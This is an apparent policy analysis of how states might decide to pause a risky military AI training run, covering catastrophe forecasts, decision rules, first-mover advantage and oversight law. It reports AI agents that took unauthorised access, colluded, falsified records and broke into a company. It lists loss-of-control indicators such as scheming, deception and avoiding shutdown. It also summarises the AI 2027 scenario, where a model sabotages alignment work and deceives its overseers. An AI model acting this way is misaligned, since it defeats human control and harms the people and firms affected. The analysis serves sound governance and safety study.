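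### Expert forecasts of catastrophe

If neither tests nor theory can supply the probability, a government can ask people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this between 19 May and 10 June 2026 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and it asked separately about worlds with slow and rapid AI progress. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

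| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimated risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An official who thought the two cases equally likely would put the risk at 0.54%, and most of that figure would come from the rapid case. Uncertainty about what models will be able to do therefore makes the risk uncertain too.

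A state can't use any of these numbers directly to decide on a single run. They cover all AI, including deliberate misuse by people, and a disaster that killed 10% of humanity might not be permanent. They also predate the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's estimates are far below the national security practitioners' median of 33% for AI operating outside human control, but the practitioners were answering a much looser question.

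LEAP also asked about a smaller disaster, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause one by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 70%. The public said 35%. Forecasters can eventually check forecasts of such disasters against what happens, which they could not do after extinction.

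### Warning signs instead of a probability

Intelligence agencies often face threats whose probability they can't calculate. They draw up a list of signs that would appear if the threat were growing and watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that later surveyed the practitioners. They proposed seven indicators:

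- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to obey
- manipulating people, or working with other AI systems to get round human control
- deceiving people systematically
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources or access without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in a new situation
- drifting gradually away from intended behaviour

They combined these with a scale from 0, where nobody has seen any of the signs, to 5, where control has broken down and corrections no longer work. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. They appear in deployed systems in isolated cases at level 2 and in a consistent pattern at level 3. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

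When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published this in February 2026, researchers had already seen all seven signs somewhere. A government therefore can no longer get much warning from the mere presence of a sign, and would have to track how often each one appears and how serious it is.

The July break-in is hard to place on the scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents took access they hadn't been given, worked together against their instructions, falsified records and broke into a real company, which closely resembles level 4. Because the scale combines where an incident happens with how bad it is, a national programme that never releases its model could use the ambiguity to keep its official warning level low.

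Warning signs are still useful for triggering gates. A programme could decide in advance to stop the run if three signs appear in one incident, without first agreeing whether the risk is 1% or 3%. But it couldn't use the signs to calculate a cost-benefit ratio or compare its run with a rival's, because a level on this scale doesn't correspond to any probability.

### The five rules when the estimate is uncertain tenfold

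Suppose the risk figures for the example run could be ten times too high or too low. The risk of finishing now could then range from 0.2% to 20%, the risk after a pause from 0.05% to 5%, and the rival's risk from 0.4% to 40%. The table covers only cases in which all three figures are wrong by the same factor. It applies the cost-benefit rule for a state that considers a catastrophe 30 times as bad as losing the lead and counts the rival's risk.

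| Rule | If officials use the low figures | The original figures | The high figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1% on this run | Finish now | Pause, then finish | Do not finish, even after the pause |
| Cost-benefit | Finish now | Pause, then finish | Pause, then finish |
| Rival-conditional | Pause, then finish | Pause, then finish | Pause, then finish |
| Staged approval with a 1% limit | Continue to the next gate | Stop until the risk is 1% or less | Stay stopped, even after six months |
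| Mutual restraint | Stay stopped until the rival agrees | Stay stopped until the rival agrees | Stay stopped until the rival agrees |

The fixed ceiling leads to three different results depending on which estimate is used, so the law that sets the ceiling has to specify the estimate. Using the middle estimate requires the pause, while using the highest plausible estimate stops the run permanently unless the developers can narrow the range.

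The cost-benefit rule uses the average of the risk estimates, which depends mostly on the highest one. If 0.2%, 2% and 20% are equally likely, the average is 7.4%, and the break-even ratio falls from 24 to about 6.5. This kind of uncertainty therefore makes the case for pausing much stronger, so an official is wrong to argue that the risk is too uncertain to justify a delay.

The rival-conditional rule gives the same answer in every case, because it only compares risks, and multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the comparison. But it is very sensitive to an error in just one side's figures. If the programme's own figures are right but the rival's risk is really 40% rather than 4%, the total risk after a pause is over 10%, and the rule allows the programme to finish now. The same is true if the rival's 4% is right and the programme's own figures are ten times too high.

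Staged approval puts the burden of proof on the programme, so reviewers should use the high estimate of the risk. To bring that estimate down to 1%, the programme needs a middle estimate of 0.1%. This would take about 13 months if safety work halves the risk every three months. At the example's steady rate, the rival would by then have a 54% chance of having finished first. Better tests could shorten the wait by narrowing the range, even if they didn't change the middle estimate.

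Under mutual restraint, the state doesn't need an estimate to know that it must wait, but the uncertainty affects whether the rival will agree and keep its word. At a 4% risk, cheating is worthwhile for the rival below a break-even ratio of 15. That threshold rises to 150 if the rival's leaders believe the low figure of 0.4%, and falls to 1.5 if they believe the high figure of 40%. Two governments whose risk estimates from the same evidence differ tenfold could therefore disagree about whether the agreement is worth keeping, even if both fear a catastrophe equally.

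## Does being first bring a lasting military advantage?

Two governments that agreed on the risk could still disagree about the example run because they might put very different values on V, the harm of losing the lead. The strategic case for finishing now depends on both the new capability being decisive, leaving the rival unable to resist, and even a short delay giving the rival that advantage permanently. If the capability is useful but not decisive, coming second is an ordinary military setback. If it is decisive but a six-month pause seldom changes who gets it first, pausing would do little expected harm.

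### How a small lead could grow

The main reason to expect a small lead to grow is that AI can do AI research. The developer with the best model can use it to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, and so build the next model sooner. Its rival lacks that help until it catches up.

Suppose a new model makes its developer's research three times as fast, and the rival gets an equally good model six months later. In those six months the leader does work that would previously have taken 18. The rival, with its own model, then does the same work in six months. The leader is still six months ahead, but the gap between the two sides' models has tripled.

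METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, now double every 3.6 months instead of every seven. A model eight months ahead of its rival can therefore handle tasks 4.7 times as long, up from 2.2 times. This makes a lead of a few months worth more than it used to be, which is a reason to hurry.

AI can't speed up every part of research. Experiments occupy chips for days or weeks, however clever the researcher is. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged, research overall goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast.

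A six-month lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to do something the rival can't undo, such as disarming it or wrecking its training run. Aschenbrenner expects this to be possible. If he is wrong, the rival eventually gets the same capability.

### How leads shrink

Latecomers pay much less to use AI of the same capability. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a rival that arrives six months late pays a little over a quarter as much. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These figures exclude the cost of developing a model, so the rival still has to train or steal one. But if a state hoped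 to overwhelm its enemy with millions of AI hackers, the enemy would soon be able to afford just as many.

Rivals can also copy a more capable model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese developers' growing use of the technique could undercut US limits on chip sales. Rivals can get answers from a public chatbot but not from a model that a defence ministry keeps to itself, so a secret military programme would probably keep its lead for longer than a company would.

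Secrecy doesn't rule out theft, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. The next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI has roughly 3 trillion weights, which would fit on a portable drive at one byte each. The thief would still need the chips to run the model and the skill to improve it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. That advice makes sense only if the country that comes second has a chance of catching up.

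Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist James Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. Somebody would still have to build the factories, and the army would have to learn to fight with the drones. Karl Mueller, another contributor, assumes that armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

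The delay is much shorter for cyber weapons, which need no factory. A state with a six-month lead in designing aircraft would have almost no new aircraft flying before its rival caught up, but a state with the same lead in hacking could do serious damage. Officials who estimate V should therefore say which weapon they mean.

### The gap between the United States and China

Estimates of the American lead vary widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek's own results suggested V4 was only about two months behind.

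CAISI's figure is more reliable than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that weren't public. On a well-known public science test, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

A small percentage gap in scores between US and Chinese models can mean a large difference in reliability. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October. Those figures make the two countries look almost level, but on that public science test, V4 gave two and a half times as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5.

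The most relevant comparison for a defence ministry is in hacking. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
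| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |

The American lead in these tests is large, but one complete success on a simulated network with no active defenders was enough to show that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company without human help. Moonshot then published the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the model. The UK institute had already warned that defenders have only a short time before the best cyber abilities spread without safeguards (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

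All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Either country might have something better in secret.

#### The November rule on remote chips

The United States can also widen its lead by slowing China down. Chinese companies had got round limits on chip imports by renting Nvidia processors in foreign data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply them with large amounts of computing power in this way.

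Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI missed its planned November release of a 3-trillion-weight model, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, and the chip rule could delay the release into 2027.

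Suppose an American programme is eight months ahead and pauses for six. If its rival keeps up its old pace, the programme is two months ahead when it resumes. If the chip rule halves the rival's pace, the rival makes only three months' worth of progress, and the programme is five months ahead. A state that can slow its rival has less reason to skip safety work.

The rule may have less effect than the companies fear. Z.AI says that a smaller model it has already released performs as well as others roughly three or four times its size. The Chinese government could also give a military programme first claim on the chips in China. The rule would then hurt Moonshot and Z.AI much more than the military programme, which is the rival a defence ministry worries about most.

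### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent discovery shows that two developers can quickly reach the same strategic capability. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

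Any intelligence agency would want such a discovery to itself, but both companies had made it. If either had paused, the other could still have given it to the US government. This is some evidence that important capabilities become achievable for several developers at about the same time. It is weaker evidence about China, because Anthropic and OpenAI have access to similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers. The announcement also shows only that both had their results by early December, and one may have been months ahead.

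The discovery will lose much of its value as people replace the weak algorithms. Both companies brought forward their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, to the first half of 2027. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the same change. A state that kept the discovery secret could use it for longer, and could also read messages it had recorded years earlier, which no later upgrade can protect. That would be very valuable for spying, but it wouldn't leave a rival unable to defend itself.

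### Could AI defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI wouldn't be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. To escape the threat of retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop every one that survived.

To launch a successful surprise attack on a rival's nuclear forces, a state would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would also have to work the first time, since nobody could rehearse the attack. The rival could make the task harder with decoys and random movements. Missile defence has similar problems, and even a perfect system wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived by ship. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the United States'. Its nuclear weapons still protect it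 from invasion, and it hasn't given them up despite American military superiority.

The argument is strong, but it has gaps. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders or military officers at will, though he considers such an AI fanciful. The defences he describes take time to build, so the rival would be most vulnerable in the first months after a breakthrough. He also accepts that AI could help a state achieve more limited goals. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. V is therefore well above zero even if nobody can conquer a nuclear power.

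Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage might still attack to prevent it, which is the danger of war described in *The Manhattan Trap*.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, about eight times as long as the pause in the example run. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians still argue about how much. Afterwards, it let the United States bring most of its soldiers home while still promising to protect Western Europe. It may also have deterred a Soviet attack there, if Stalin ever considered one.

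But the monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its grip on Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia, where communists took power in February 1948. It also didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade. The Soviet Union also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It then built its own bomb, closely copying an American design that spies had passed on.

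The United States gained little from its nuclear lead partly because it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, while the Soviet army was large enough to overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war. A few public figures called for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but Truman rejected the idea.

A supporter of racing could fairly reply that software is different, because a state can make thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has enough chips. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons during those four years, whereas China has hundreds today. A country that led in AI would therefore find it harder to threaten its rival than Truman did.

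### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that officials' recommendations depend strongly on how much advantage they expect from being first. They describe six runs of "Two Moonshots", a RAND exercise that imitates a top-level security meeting. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the participants recommend a course of action to the President. Girven, who also works on the exercises, says each run takes two hours.

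In the first turn, participants learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company told the government it had already passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct support.

Participants who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more likely. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold China back, while those who put safety first were willing to trade some of the lead for an understanding with China.

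Six runs are too few to show how common each view is among real officials. The exercise also can't show that beliefs about being first caused the recommendations, because people who already distrust China may be quicker to believe that its lead would last. But participants had to decide whether to trust claims about AGI they couldn't check, including one from a company that wanted the government's help. Many wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

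### The value of V and the cost of a pause

If the rival gets the capability first, its lead may be decisive and permanent, or it may last only until the programme catches up. V is an average of these two outcomes. Let *p* be the chance that the lead is decisive, and *d* how bad permanent defeat would be as a fraction of L, the harm of the catastrophe. Suppose a temporary lead for the rival is a thousandth as bad as the catastrophe. This is already a high figure, since a thousandth of 8 billion deaths is 8 million. Then:

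V = *p* × *d* × L + (1 − *p*) × 0.001 × L

With the rival's risk included, finishing the example run now is better only if V is more than L ÷ 24. The table shows how likely a decisive lead must be for V to reach that level.

| How bad permanent defeat would be, compared with the catastrophe | Chance of a decisive lead needed to justify finishing now |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 41% |
| One-quarter as bad | 16% |
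| Half as bad | 8% |
| Equally bad | 4% |

The history of the nuclear monopoly and Fearon's argument make a figure of 41% very hard to defend, but they don't rule out 4%. An official who considers permanent foreign rule as bad as extinction could therefore accept all of this evidence and still want to finish the training run now. Because the disagreement is mostly about values, better intelligence about the rival might not settle it.

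How much a state gives up by pausing also depends on how often a six-month delay would lose it the lead. If every gap in Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months were equally likely, the chance of a gap below six months would be 20%, and the example run's break-even ratio would fall from 24 to 15. The average gap is only seven months, so short gaps are probably more common than this assumes, and the example's 25% looks about right. Six months is also a substantial delay technically. Epoch AI found that the best models gain 14 points a year on its index, or about 7 points in six months, which is nearly as much as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

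A shorter pause looks much better. The gap between public American and Chinese models has never fallen below four months since 2023, so an American developer could have paused for three months at any time since then and probably stayed ahead. In the example run, a three-month pause has a break-even ratio of 12 if safety work halves the risk every three months and the rival's chance of finishing first rises steadily. An official who considers permanent defeat a tenth as bad as the catastrophe would need to be about 83% sure that the rival's lead would be decisive before refusing the pause.

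## Who decides, and whether a rule would hold under pressure

An official convinced a run should pause still needs the authority to order the pause and superiors who won't reverse it. None of the main federal documents of 2026 gives anyone the specific job of stopping a dangerous training run. The published rules of the European Union, Britain and China do little to restrain military training runs.

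### What the American documents cover

| Document | Does it cover training? | Does it mention loss of control? | Does it set a threshold? | Who could use it to stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Only if a developer volunteers a model still under development | No | Yes, for hacking ability, but it is classified | Nobody |
| Memorandum NSPM-11, 5 June | Not specifically | It requires systems to be "controllable" | Not in the public text | Agency heads, under their ordinary authority |
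| Industry accord, 29 September | Yes | It covers alignment and unintended hacking | No | The company itself |
| Framework for frontier models, August | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order applies to models whose hacking ability is above a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), so it wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at manipulating its overseers. If a defence ministry never released its model to partners, the 30 days would never begin.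 The order expressly doesn't authorise the government to require a licence for developing or releasing a model.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closer to the problem of control. It requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary. A system that people couldn't stop would fail that test. But the test applies to AI that agencies adopt, and the memorandum also lets them develop their own without setting conditions on training runs. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may set some.

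NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in China, links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Commanders have good reason to want systems that suppliers can't switch off in a war, but a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model already in military use would also need the government's approval to shut it down.

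The memorandum replaced one that President Biden had issued in 2024. Biden's memorandum came with a framework of prohibited and "high-impact" uses, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, so it too was mainly about how agencies used models. Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest of any American rule to covering training. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests, but it didn't give anyone the power to stop a run. Its definition of a risky model included one that could evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

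The September accord covers training. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies promise to fix the problems they find, but they don't promise to stop a run while they do so. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. A government-owned project would have no board of directors, so it would need another form of oversight in place of the board committee. The executive order Trump signed the same day matters much less here. It makes "Super Intelligence" the government's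 preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

#### Is there already a licensing system?

Under the June order, officials designed the voluntary framework for frontier models, finished it in early August and kept it private. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Lawfare) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

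In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, though not officially. As evidence, he notes that on 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July.

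This is persuasive about releases, because an administration that had promised not to require permission took a model off the market within days, without a new law. Just Security, a legal forum, had argued that the courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no statute behind it, but export controls gave officials another way to act. But the episode is weak evidence that anyone would stop a training run. According to the Fudan analysis, the Commerce Department was worried about Chinese and Russian military users getting the models, and that concern would disappear if the government kept the model for itself.

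### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, is the strictest of the foreign rules, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether a ministry or a company builds the system. It ends if someone puts the system to civilian use, so a company that sold a model to both an army and the public would still be subject to the Act.

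The Act's rules for civilian general-purpose models apply during training. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that figure, which may be before the run ends. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control among the risks. The Commission can make a company restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, but the Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a run. In the example run, a European government could ignore all of these rules.

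Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but relies on developers to take part voluntarily. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues consider this a more established government role than the American one. The Ministry of Defence's separate 2024 directive on dependable AI covers development as well as use, but doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe.

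China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public. A voluntary safety framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated in 2025, discusses loss of control, but neither document specifies who could stop a military training run. The decision would presumably belong to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, but outsiders know very little about how it would assess the risk.

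### Why officials might drop a sound rule

The officials who judge the danger often want the weapon too. NSPM-11 directs the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence to bring the most advanced models into service quickly and to help write the strategy for managing AI's risks. The intelligence director also collects information on foreign AI and, as Carter reported, leads the new Super Intelligence Force. The NSA director sets the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and his agency values that same ability for its own operations. Even an honest official who reports a serious risk then has to explain the delay it causes.

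The United States has had this problem before. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained for years that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies.

Secrecy makes the conflict worse because it removes the people most likely to object. Harry Truman led a Senate investigation of wartime spending, but the secretary of war persuaded him not to look into the Manhattan Project, and he learned the details only after he became president. A secret AI run would also exclude most independent researchers, including many who know how such models fail. The secrecy would alarm the rival too. The Fudan analysis objects that outsiders can't tell how the classified annex will change American rules on autonomous weapons, and predicts that faster American adoption will push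 other countries to catch up. American analysts have at least as much trouble finding out what China plans.

Leaders also tend to hear about a rival's progress in its most alarming form. In 2005 a presidential commission on the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons found that President Bush's daily briefings had been "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the formal estimate, which was itself wrong. Short reports leave out qualifications, and repetition makes one weak source look like several. NSPM-11 could make this problem worse, because it orders the intelligence director to concentrate on foreign AI that threatens the United States. A rule that depends on a rival's conduct also needs evidence that the rival is being careful, which nobody has a strong reason to collect.

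#### How far would an estimate have to move?

In the example run, four of the five rules depend on an estimate that an official could skew. The table shows the change that would let the programme finish now, or at least pass its next gate. The cost-benefit row is for a state that considers a catastrophe 30 times as bad as losing the lead and includes the rival's risk in its calculation. The row also allows for the 60% chance that the finished model has major weapons capability, since the state loses its lead by finishing second only if the model has that capability.

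| Rule | Estimate to change | Original figure | Figure that permits the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1% | The programme's own risk | 2% | 1% |
| Cost-benefit | The rival's chance of finishing first | 25% | Just over 27% |
| Rival-conditional | The rival's chance of finishing first | 25% | 43% |
| Staged approval with a 1% limit | The programme's own risk, on evidence that reviewers accept | 2% | 1% |
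| Mutual restraint | None | The rival hasn't agreed | The rival agrees |

The cost-benefit rule is by far the easiest to get round. Suppose five analysts put the rival's chance of finishing first at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The average is 25%, so the programme should pause. If someone leaves out the lowest estimate as unrealistic, the average rises to almost 29% and the rule would allow the programme to finish. Reporting only the highest estimate would defeat the rival-conditional rule too.

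The ceiling needs a bigger change, and the estimate concerns the programme's own model, which auditors can examine. Mutual restraint doesn't rely on an estimate that someone could adjust, but it does depend on leaders staying interested. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected the calls despite progress at a summit with Xi. By November, the two presidents were making joint commitments again.

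### The vote in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, centers on a decision made under this kind of pressure. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that makes about a year's progress in AI research every week. The company's safety team suspects the model is working against it. On some alignment tasks, Agent-4 does better when researchers add random noise to its computations, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Agent-4 hasn't tried to escape.

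After an employee leaks these concerns, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to an older model. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese project, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

The scenario then has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with quick fixes that remove the warning signs. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 8–2 to cut off the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to think together. The copies then have to write to each other in English, which lets researchers catch the model lying, and the company shuts it down. The president protects the American lead by moving other companies' computing power to OpenBrain.

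Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose both votes and both outcomes, so the scenario is not evidence of how a real committee would behave or how likely either ending is. Agent-4 is also a finished model in internal use, whereas the example run is only halfway through training. But both endings start from the same facts, which makes it easier to see how a committee's design could matter.

If continuing had required two-thirds of the ten members, or seven votes, the 6–4 vote would have stopped Agent-4. Suppose that news about the rival raises each member's chance of voting to continue from 40% to 60%, and that members decide independently. The chance of at least six votes to continue rises from 17% to 63%, and the chance of at least seven rises from 5% to 38%. A supermajority rule therefore helps, but bad news can still change the outcome. Real members would hear the same briefing and each other's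 arguments, so they would be more likely to change their votes together.

The choice of options matters at least as much, because a chair who offers only "continue" and "abandon" makes continuing more likely. The 8–2 majority voted for a limited step that slowed the work and produced better evidence without giving up Agent-4, so members who would have rejected a full shutdown could support it. In the example run, a month of tests for a hidden flaw would serve the same purpose.

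Even the scenario's happier ending leaves enormous power with a handful of people. A committee that can stop a dangerous model can also decide whom a safe one will serve. The scenario does not recommend this ending as a plan.

#### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The United States faced a similar choice after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight who attended the October meeting advised against it. The commissioners then opposed it by three votes to two.

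Truman turned to a smaller committee of the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. The committee said yes, and Truman approved the programme.

Truman's question was a crude version of the rival-conditional rule, since he asked only what the rival could do and not whether an American delay would make anyone safer. His worry was still reasonable. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and they tested a powerful one in 1955. The advisers were independent and well informed, and they gave their advice in time, but they lost because nothing obliged the president to answer their arguments.

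### Remedies and their weak points

A state could set its limits before the run, when nobody knows whose project they will stop. But a leader can withdraw a limit as easily as he imposed it, as when NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum in one sentence. A law passed by Congress would be harder to change, but it could become outdated quickly and would probably need to allow waivers. Waivers tend to go to whatever is most useful. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year. Fudan University cites reports that the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws, while the Pentagon was trying to phase out the company's products. A waiver for a dangerous run should therefore be short and expire unless someone renews it.

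Independent assessors would help with the conflict of interest. They need fixed terms, their own budget and an employer outside the defence ministry. The September accord is weaker because each company chooses its own auditor. One objection is that the programme controls the evidence and the government can withdraw the assessors' security clearances. Another is that a veto would let unelected experts overrule elected leaders on national defence. A reasonable compromise is to let the assessors stop the run temporarily and to require that any decision to overrule them be made in writing by an elected leader.

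That leader should be a named person who signs the decision. American law already requires the president to approve covert operations in a written "finding", so that nobody can later pretend not to have known. NSPM-20 sends the riskiest nuclear launches to the president for a similar reason. NSPM-11 applies the same idea on a smaller scale by requiring agency heads to report waivers without delegating the job. But a signature works by making the signer fear blame, and here that fear favors continuing, because a president who pauses and loses the lead will be blamed for the rest of his life, while nobody would survive to blame him if continuing caused human extinction. He should therefore have to sign the order, the risk estimate, and an explanation of why a shorter pause wouldn't do.

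A rule could also require someone to write the best case against continuing. Truman's advisers had done that, so the rule would have to go further and make the decision-maker reply. One weakness of assigned dissent is that colleagues know the critic is playing a part. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than someone who really disagreed. A government would do better to find a qualified person who actually opposes the run. But even sincere dissent is easy to ignore. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly disputed the claim in the 2002 estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the war went ahead.

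Legislators could check the executive. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. His proposal mainly addresses presidents who restrict too much, whereas the worry with a weapons programme is that a president will restrict too little. Disclosure and an override could help in both cases.

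The law on covert operations is again a useful model, but it also shows the limits of oversight in secret. The president must normally inform the intelligence committees, but in exceptional cases may tell only eight senior members of Congress. Those members can't veto the operation, and secrecy can make it hard for them to understand it. After a similarly restricted briefing on the NSA's surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" it, because he couldn't consult his staff or a lawyer.

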